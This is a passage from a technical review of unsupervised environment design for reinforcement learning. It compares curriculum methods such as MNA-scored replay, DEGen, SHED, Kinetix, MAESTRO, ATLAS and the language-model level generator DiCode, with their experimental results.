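On small key mazes, most of the gain over earlier replay methods comes from the MNA score. Replacing MaxMC with MNA raised PLR from 29% to 84% and ACCEL from 72% to 90%, with no change to how either method generates levels. With the older scores, PLR did worse than random sampling, probably because replay concentrated on mazes that didn't need the key.

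At 21 × 21, the generator matters much more. PLR, ACCEL and DEGen all used MNA there, so the 37-point gap between DEGen and PLR comes from how they produce levels. The experiments don't show how Sampling for Learnability, or PLR and ACCEL with the older scores, would do on large grids.

DEGen also needs MNA. When its teacher learned to maximise positive value loss or MaxMC instead, the students did no better than with random levels, and usually did worse. This may be because a trained teacher exploits the flaws in a score more thoroughly than random search does.

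Using MNA as the score isn't enough to make an ordinary learned teacher work, however. When the teacher built the whole level first, the student reached only 34% on mazes without a key and 8% on mazes with one. The teacher's levels lacked variety despite an entropy bonus, which had helped PAIRED in *Stabilizing Unsupervised Environment Design with a Learned Adversary*. Starting the student at a random position, as DEGen does, still left the results below those of random sampling.

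### Sokoban and computing time

MNA did less well in Sokoban, a puzzle in which the student pushes boxes onto marked cells. The researchers trained students on 9 × 9 grids and tested them on 20 existing puzzles, again with eight runs:

| Method | Positive value loss | MaxMC | MNA |
|---|---|---|---|
| PLR | 13% | 36% | 36% |
| ACCEL | 16% | 51% | 21% |
| DEGen | – | – | 49% |

ACCEL did 30 points worse with MNA than with MaxMC. Mead and colleagues suggest that most random Sokoban levels are impossible and many of the rest are hard, so selecting hard levels helps less. ACCEL could also add or remove a box and its target in a single edit, which makes it easy to raise the difficulty gradually. Students trained on purely random levels solved none of the puzzles, and four of the puzzles were not solved by any method.

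DEGen also takes much longer to train. A maze run took about 26 hours on one graphics processor, compared with 7 hours for PLR and 6 for ACCEL. The researchers compared the methods at equal numbers of student policy updates, which leaves out the teacher's extra computation. On small mazes, replay with MNA is probably the better choice. On 21 × 21 grids, PLR might close some of the gap if it trained for as long as DEGen, but the researchers didn't test this.

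### Where gradual generation is possible

DEGen requires the student to see only part of the level at a time. If the student sees the whole level from the start, the teacher has to build all of it before the first move. Parameters such as friction or gravity don't fit the method well either, because they usually affect the student from the first step.

The simulator must also show which parameters determine what the student is about to see. This is simple in a grid, where each cell is a parameter, but much harder in a 3D game or for a robot with a camera. Mead and colleagues suggest replacing the simulator with a world model that generates the student's observations directly, guided by a score such as MNA. *Imagined Autocurricula* does part of this by running UED inside a learned world model. Its agents performed strongly in new environments, although the world model had learned from a narrower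 set of data. But it selects imagined levels by replay rather than training a teacher to build them.

### A teacher for students with little training time

With the settings that Mead and colleagues list for 13 × 13 mazes, each student trains on about 3.9 billion simulator steps. Li, Tio and Varakantham (2026), in *Efficient Unsupervised Environment Design through Hierarchical Policy Representation Learning*, consider the opposite situation, where a teacher can generate only 50 training environments per student. Their method, SHED (Synthetically-enhanced Hierarchical Environment Design), treats a student's entire training as one episode for the teacher:

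1. The student plays a fixed set of 10 or 15 evaluation environments. Its scores, p₁ to p_m, are what the teacher observes.
2. The teacher chooses the parameters of the next training environment.
3. The student trains there with PPO and then plays the evaluation environments again.
4. The teacher receives a reward based on the changes in the scores, ω_i = p_i′ − p_i.

SHED is called hierarchical because one step for the teacher contains a whole phase of training for the student. The teacher's reward is

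R = Σ_i ω_i − η · (standard deviation of the ω_i) / |mean of the ω_i|

The second term discourages uneven progress. If three scores each rise by 10, the total is 30 and the penalty is zero. If one rises by 40 and the other two fall by 5, the total is again 30, but with η = 1 the penalty is 2.6.

Summed over a student's training, the first term equals the final total score minus the initial one, so the teacher loses little by making the student worse for a while. In a test with η = 10, the students' performance fell sharply and then rose steadily, and they still finished ahead of students trained with the competing methods.

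*Enhancing the Hierarchical Environment Design via Generative Trajectory Modeling* (Li and Varakantham, 2023), an earlier version of SHED, used the sum of the absolute changes as its first term, which also rewards the teacher when scores fall. The 2026 version corrects this.

Each teacher step requires a phase of student training, so the teacher gets little real experience. SHED supplements it with a diffusion model, a network that generates data by gradually removing noise. Given the student's current scores and a randomly chosen training environment, the model generates plausible scores for the student after training there. The teacher learns from a mixture of real and generated steps, which its off-policy algorithm allows.

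A theorem supports using a finite set of evaluation environments, but it assumes that small changes in an environment's parameters cause only small changes in the student's performance. The locked-door mazes violate this assumption because one extra wall can turn success into failure. The required set can also be very large. Dividing each of the walker's eight terrain parameters into just five intervals gives 390,625 combinations, whereas the experiment used 15 environments.

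Li and colleagues compared SHED with random levels, PAIRED and two versions of ACCEL in a lunar-landing simulator, on the two-legged walker's courses and in mazes. Each method trained 50 students in succession, and the comparison used the last one, over five runs. SHED had the highest average performance in all three domains, though ACCEL did better on some of the landing tests. Without the data generated by the diffusion model, SHED only matched ACCEL in the landing simulator and the mazes. In the 2023 version, SHED came close to ACCEL on the walking courses but did not beat it.

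The tight budget puts ACCEL at a disadvantage. Each student had 1,000 PPO updates, compared with 30,000 in ACCEL's original walking experiments. Training SHED's teacher also took about 2,500 environments, as many as 50 students use, so the method is worthwhile mainly when there are many students to train. The 50-environment limit doesn't include the repeated evaluations, which could also take a lot of resources outside a simulator.

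Li and colleagues expect SHED to become less efficient when the teacher has many parameters to set. They avoided this problem in the mazes by having the teacher choose difficulty levels for a few features, such as size and number of turns, and asking ChatGPT to generate a matching maze.

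## Very large design spaces: physics scenes, opponents and code

In most of the experiments so far, θ changes a maze, a racetrack or terrain, while the student's task stays the same. Researchers have also widened Θ to cover the rules, the goal, the opponent or the program that runs the level. Most settings in such a space are useless for training because they are impossible, trivial or broken, and the teacher's work is therefore largely to filter them out.

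### AdA and its 25 billion tasks

*Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (DeepMind's Adaptive Agents Team, 2023) trained an agent called AdA in XLand 2.0, a 3D world with more than 10⁴⁰ possible tasks. Each task combines a world (the terrain and its objects) with a game (a goal and a list of *production rules*). For example, a rule might replace a yellow sphere and a black cube with a purple cube when the two come close together. Some rules can be hidden from the agent. In training, AdA played each task up to six times in a row and kept its memory between trials, so it could experiment in early trials and use what it found in later ones.

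The team generated a pool of 25 billion tasks in advance and compared two ways of choosing from it with uniform sampling:

- *No-op filtering* plays ten episodes of a candidate task with AdA's current policy and ten with a policy that does nothing. It accepts the task only if AdA's scores vary, differ enough from the do-nothing scores and are not already high in more than five episodes.
- A version of Robust PLR keeps a buffer of 1,000 tasks and scores them by the size of the temporal-difference errors in the last trial. Errors in earlier trials can be large simply because AdA is still experimenting.

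Both methods clearly beat uniform sampling in median test score, on the first trial and after several. PLR did better than no-op filtering, especially when AdA had many trials. The chosen tasks became more complex over time, although neither method measured complexity. The Adaptive Agents Team compared only one training run per method because they had seen little variation between runs.

Agents trained on a pool of 200 million tasks scored lower than agents trained on a pool of 25 billion, and the gap was wider for the larger of two networks. Large networks can apparently overfit even to 200 million tasks.

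The final single-player agent trained for 100 billion steps. This took about five weeks on 64 processors, including a week to train a smaller agent that it imitated at the start. On 30 hand-made tasks, its scores mostly rose over repeated trials at least as steeply as those of human players. The curriculum contributed to this, but AdA's memory network and the early imitation also helped considerably.

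### How Kinetix generates a physics scene

*Kinetix* (Matthews, Beukman and colleagues, 2024) introduces a two-dimensional simulator whose scenes contain only circles, convex polygons, joints and thrusters. These parts are enough to build a walking robot, a lunar lander or a pinball table. The student must always make a green shape touch a blue one, which earns a reward of 1. It loses 1 if the green shape touches a red one, and either contact ends the episode. A small extra reward encourages the student to bring the green and blue shapes closer together.

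The random generator works as follows:

1. It starts with an empty room and adds shapes one at a time, either free or attached to an existing shape. It tries to redraw any shape that would overlap another.
2. It makes sure that the scene has exactly one green shape, one blue shape and at least one motor or thruster for the student to control.
3. It discards the scene if a policy that does nothing would solve it.

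Many of the remaining scenes are impossible to solve, and there is no fast way to identify them. Matthews and colleagues therefore used Sampling for Learnability, which gives a score of zero to any level the student never solves. In each round, the student plays 12,288 random scenes for 512 steps each, and the 1,024 with the highest learnability supply half of the training levels for the next 128 updates. Scoring takes about 6.3 million simulation steps and the updates take about 67 million, so selecting levels adds only about 9% to the number of steps.

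The student trains with PPO for 5 billion steps. Its network is a transformer, the type used in language models. The network processes a scene as a set of parts, so the same student can control scenes with different numbers of shapes and motors.

### What the Kinetix student can do in hand-made scenes

The researchers designed 74 test scenes in three sizes. Without further training, students solved most of the small scenes and some of the medium ones. Progress was slow and uneven on the large ones, probably because more of the large random scenes are impossible. Students trained with Sampling for Learnability did better at every size than those trained on purely random scenes, who did worse on large scenes than a policy that picks actions at random.

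Removing the do-nothing filter made little difference to Sampling for Learnability. This makes sense, because a scene that can be solved by doing nothing soon has a success rate near 100% and therefore a learnability near zero.

PLR and ACCEL did not significantly improve on random scenes in preliminary tests in Kinetix, although PLR had worked well for AdA. The scores may be part of the reason, since AdA's version of PLR used temporal-difference errors and the Kinetix runs used MaxMC. The later work on training stability found higher returns with PLR than with random levels in Kinetix, so the result may also depend on the settings.

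In another test, the blue shape was out of reach at the top of the scene, and the student could do no better than move its body directly underneath. It did this very well with a car and with a body driven by thrusters, and less well with a snake. With 2,000 random bodies, the body's position still followed the blue shape's, but more weakly, so the student had learned something about moving unfamiliar bodies.

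The trained student was also a good starting point for learning a specific scene. Matthews and colleagues took a student trained on medium scenes, continued its training separately on each large test scene, and compared it with new students trained on that scene alone. The pre-trained student learned faster overall. It learned to solve difficult versions of the hopper and the two-legged walker. It had failed at both before the extra training, and new students couldn't solve them consistently. But on one scene with a large thruster and obstacles, it learned more slowly than a new student.

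The clearest case is a car that has to jump a gap. It must first reverse away from the target to gain speed, which the distance reward penalises. A student trained from scratch never reached the target in a billion steps. A student already trained on random large scenes succeeded about 5% of the time when it first encountered the scene. Those successes were enough for it to learn from, and it became reliable after a little more training. Earlier training made this difference on only 2 of the 74 scenes.

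### Choosing the opponent together with the level

In a competitive game, the difficulty of a level depends on who else is in it. An open room can be hard against an opponent that attacks head-on, while winding corridors can be hard against a defensive one. Samvelyan, Khan and colleagues (2023), in *MAESTRO*, therefore treat the opponent as part of what the teacher chooses. An example from the paper gives the student's regret for three opponents and four levels:

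| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opponent A | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.325 |
| Opponent B | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.325 |
| Opponent C | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.35 |
| Average | 0.3 | 0.33 | 0.4 | 0.3 | |

A teacher that chooses the level and the opponent separately picks level 3 and opponent C, because they have the highest average regrets. That pair has a regret of 0.4, but the highest regret in the table is 0.6, for opponent A in level 1. The teacher can find that pair only by comparing pairs.

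MAESTRO searches for such pairs with a version of Robust PLR:

1. It stores frozen copies of the student from earlier in training and uses them as opponents. Each copy has its own level buffer.
2. It usually picks the opponent whose buffer contains the level with the highest estimated regret. Every other opponent keeps a small chance of selection.
3. It runs one round of Robust PLR against that opponent, using the opponent's level buffer.
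4. After many episodes, it adds a copy of the current student to the opponents.

With frozen copies, each stored regret estimate always refers to the same opponent. In ordinary *self-play*, the student plays against its current self, so the opponent changes with every update and stored estimates soon go out of date.

Samvelyan and colleagues tested MAESTRO in a laser-tag game and in two-car racing. They compared it with six alternatives, each pairing random levels or Robust PLR with one of three standard ways of choosing opponents. Students played each other on 13 hand-made laser-tag levels and 21 Formula One tracks, and MAESTRO's students had the best overall results in both games. They also beat specialists that had trained only on the test level for the same number of updates. When the researchers measured regret on 16 random levels against every stored opponent, choosing the level and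 opponent separately again missed the pair with the highest regret.

In laser tag, the choice of level interacted with the choice of opponent. MAESTRO's grids grew at first, while the student was learning to navigate. They shrank once stronger opponents had joined the population, because players meet sooner in a small maze.

The theory covers two-player zero-sum games. At equilibrium, the teacher chooses levels for high regret, and the student plays as well as possible on them against opponents that know which level they are in. If the student can also see the whole level, it plays a Nash equilibrium strategy on every level the teacher uses. Samvelyan and colleagues leave open when training would reach such an equilibrium.

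### Tasks that don't fit their levels

Kinetix uses one goal for every scene. A teacher that also chooses the task can set an impossible one, such as opening a red door in a level with no doors. *Beyond Fixed Tasks* measures how common this is in MiniGrid. Its method, ATLAS, represents each task as a *reward machine*, a diagram of stages with a condition for moving from one to the next. "Go to a ball, then go to a red square" has three stages: the start, the stage after reaching the ball, and the finish.

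When the researchers drew tasks and levels independently, only 2.7% of the pairs were solvable. Students trained on these random pairs solved almost none of the test problems. Students trained with Robust PLR or ACCEL, applied to whole pairs, did far better. The share of solvable pairs in these methods' buffers rose to nearly 100% during training, because unsolvable pairs have no regret.

The researchers then restricted each task to objects present in its level, which raised the share of solvable pairs to 83.4%. Random sampling now matched the other methods, at about 92% on the hand-made tests. Robust PLR and ACCEL gained only 1 to 3 points from the change. Most of their advantage in the first experiment therefore came from removing impossible pairs, which a better generator could also do.

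Checking the objects does not remove every impossible pair, since a key may exist but be out of reach. Proving that a pair is solvable may require solving it. Some pairs also become impossible during play. In one hand-made problem, the student has to face a square, and unlocking the door to the wrong square makes the task unsolvable.

ACCEL learned faster than Robust PLR and did better on the hardest problems, but it needed long sequences of edits. Making 7 to 10 edits at a time worked well, while making three lowered performance by about 15% and making only one lowered it by about 40%. This may be because changing a task often requires a matching change to the level before the pair is solvable again.

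### Dreaming in Code, where a language model writes the level

*Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* introduces DiCode, which represents a level as a Python program. The program builds the starting world, adjusts the rules and sets a goal, and a fixed game engine runs it. The same program produces a new layout in each episode.

In the game Craftax, the student gathers resources, makes tools and fights its way down through dungeon floors. Many steps depend on earlier ones. For example, a student without iron armour seldom survives long on the lower floors, so it gets little practice there. A generated level can start the student with better equipment, weaken the monsters or place a workbench nearby.

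DiCode starts with four hand-written levels, covering mining coal, fighting a zombie, making a pickaxe and surviving. It then repeats this loop:

1. It picks a parent level from an archive of earlier levels.
2. A language model, Qwen3-235B, receives the parent's description and the student's success rates on the parent and in the real game. It writes a description of a new level.
3. The same model turns the description into a program, using similar programs as examples.
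4. The student plays the program briefly, and DiCode discards it if it fails to compile or crashes.
5. The student trains with PPO on a mixture of the real game, new levels and replayed ones. Its results go back into the archive.

DiCode lets a level become a parent only if the student succeeds at least half the time on that level and less than a quarter of the time on each of its existing children. It then chooses among the eligible levels in proportion to learnability. For three eligible levels with success rates of 50%, 75% and 95%, the probabilities are about 52%, 39% and 10%. This focuses the search on levels where the student has managed one step but not the next. For example, after the student learned to make iron armour in a level with the workstations already built, the model wrote a child level without them.

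Craftax also gives points for easy actions such as eating, so a student can collect those points instead of pursuing a level's goal. Its success rate is then close to zero whether or not the level is too hard, so the language model can't use that rate to judge difficulty. DiCode therefore adds a bonus for completing the goal, normally twice the student's latest average return in the real game.

### What DiCode gains in Craftax

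The experiment compared DiCode with random levels, PLR, Sampling for Learnability and ordinary training on the default game. All of them used the same kind of student for 2 billion steps, with eight runs each. On 1,024 new worlds, DiCode's average return was 48.55 and the best competitor's was 41.59. That competitor was ordinary training, so none of the older UED methods beat having no curriculum at all. The largest differences were in skills that depend on many earlier steps:

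| Achievement | DiCode | Best competitor |
|---|---|---|
| Make iron armour | 47% | 15% |
| Reach the second dungeon floor | 32% | 9% |
| Defeat a gnome warrior | 15% | 0% |
| Defeat a gnome archer | 11% | 0% |
| Make a diamond sword | 6% | 3% |

The older UED methods could choose only the random seed that determines the terrain. They couldn't change the starting equipment or the strength of the monsters, so some of DiCode's advantage comes from a richer set of environment parameters. Versions of DiCode with one part changed, each run five times, show how much the parts matter:

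| Version | Average return |
|---|---|
| Full DiCode | 48.55 |
| Random choice of parent | 46.44 |
| Language model with 80 billion parameters | 45.88 |
| Language model with 30 billion parameters | 44.38 |
| Model sets only the goal, not the world or rules | 42.82 |
| Model sees neither the parent nor the student's results | 41.12 |

A model without feedback did no better than ordinary training (last row), so writing levels freely isn't enough. Choosing parents at random lowers the average by only two points, but success against the gnomes falls below 1%. None of the versions made random edits to the same settings, as ACCEL would, so it remains unclear how much of the benefit requires a language model.

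DiCode is also slow. A run took about 32 hours, compared with 9 for ordinary training on the same type of hardware, and the language model ran on four additional graphics processors. Compiling new programs took nearly half of that time. The comparison stopped every method at 2 billion steps, but at its usual speed ordinary training could have run for about 7 billion in 32 hours.

### OMNI-EPIC and Eurekaverse

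DiCode builds on *OMNI-EPIC* (Faldor, Cully and colleagues, 2024), which gave the language model more freedom. The model invents a task for a simulated robot, then writes code for the scene, the reward and a test for success. If the code doesn't compile, the model gets up to five attempts to repair it. A second check compares the task with the most similar ones in the archive and rejects it if the language model rates it uninteresting. The robot then trains on the task, starting from a policy that solved a similar one. If the robot fails, the language model revises the task.

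In one run, the robot learned 16 tasks and failed at 6. As in POET, each task has its own specialist, and Faldor and colleagues don't test whether any specialist can handle other tasks. OMNI-EPIC aims to keep producing new tasks indefinitely, whereas DiCode trains one student for one difficult game. OMNI-EPIC produced more tasks that were counted as both solved and interesting than its simpler versions did. But a language model judged which tasks were interesting, and OMNI-EPIC had already used such a model to select them.

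*Eurekaverse* (2024) uses code written by a language model to create terrain for robots. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* describes this work as closer to physical control than to the long chains of skills in DiCode.

### Whether a space of programs is still UED

Generating environments as code fits the formal definition of unsupervised environment design. A UPOMDP requires only that fixing θ produces an ordinary POMDP, and setting θ to a working program does that. The student's experience also remains on-policy.

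The minimax-regret guarantee also requires a teacher that maximises regret and training that reaches an equilibrium. DiCode's language model follows written instructions rather than maximising regret, and DiCode chooses parents by learnability. A fifth of the training always goes to the real game, whatever the student's regret there. The convergence proof of Monette and colleagues doesn't apply either, because it assumes a fixed, finite set of levels and DiCode's archive keeps growing. The evidence for DiCode therefore comes from its results in Craftax.

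Maximising regret over arbitrary programs would also be a poor objective. If a program can set its own rewards, doubling them doubles the regret without making the level more useful. A program could cause regret stagnation by offering a huge reward for guessing a hidden number. DiCode limits the first problem by taking its rewards from the game engine and setting the bonus itself. It also shows the student which achievements count in each level, so the goal is never hidden.

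Kinetix comes closer to meeting the theory's conditions. The student sees the whole scene and the goal never changes, so one policy could in principle be optimal in every scene. But its teacher, too, uses learnability rather than regret. MAESTRO and ATLAS keep regret as the objective, though they can only estimate it.

All five systems have to catch useless environments, and they do so in different ways:

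| System | Broken or impossible environments | Trivial environments |
|---|---|---|
| AdA | Task filter or regret estimate | Task filter or regret estimate |
| Kinetix | Overlap check, then learnability | Do-nothing test, then learnability |
| ATLAS | Regret estimate | Regret estimate |
| DiCode | Trial run, then success rate | Success rate |
| OMNI-EPIC | Compilation and repair, then revision after failed training | Check for interest |

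In DiCode, about 60% of the programs pass the trial run. The system requests 12 programs for every 10 places, so those that pass fill about 71% of the places, and replayed levels fill the rest. The system doesn't try to repair failed programs, because the benefit didn't justify the extra computation.

A program that runs without errors can still define an impossible level. If the student never solves the level, it can't become a parent. Its own parent stays eligible, so the model may get another chance to write a suitable next step. This rule doesn't distinguish an impossible level from one that is too hard for the student now.

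A mistaken test for success is harder to catch, because the student can pass it without doing the task. In OMNI-EPIC, the language model writes this test, and the results matched the judgments of 50 people only 72.7% of the time. DiCode builds its goals from achievements that the game engine already records, which makes such mistakes less likely. But with this approach, the model can't invent new game mechanics, and each new game needs a hand-written interface.

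Levels whose outcome is decided by luck can pass DiCode's checks, as they can with Sampling for Learnability. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* suggests also measuring how fast the success rate changes, since it would barely change on such a level.
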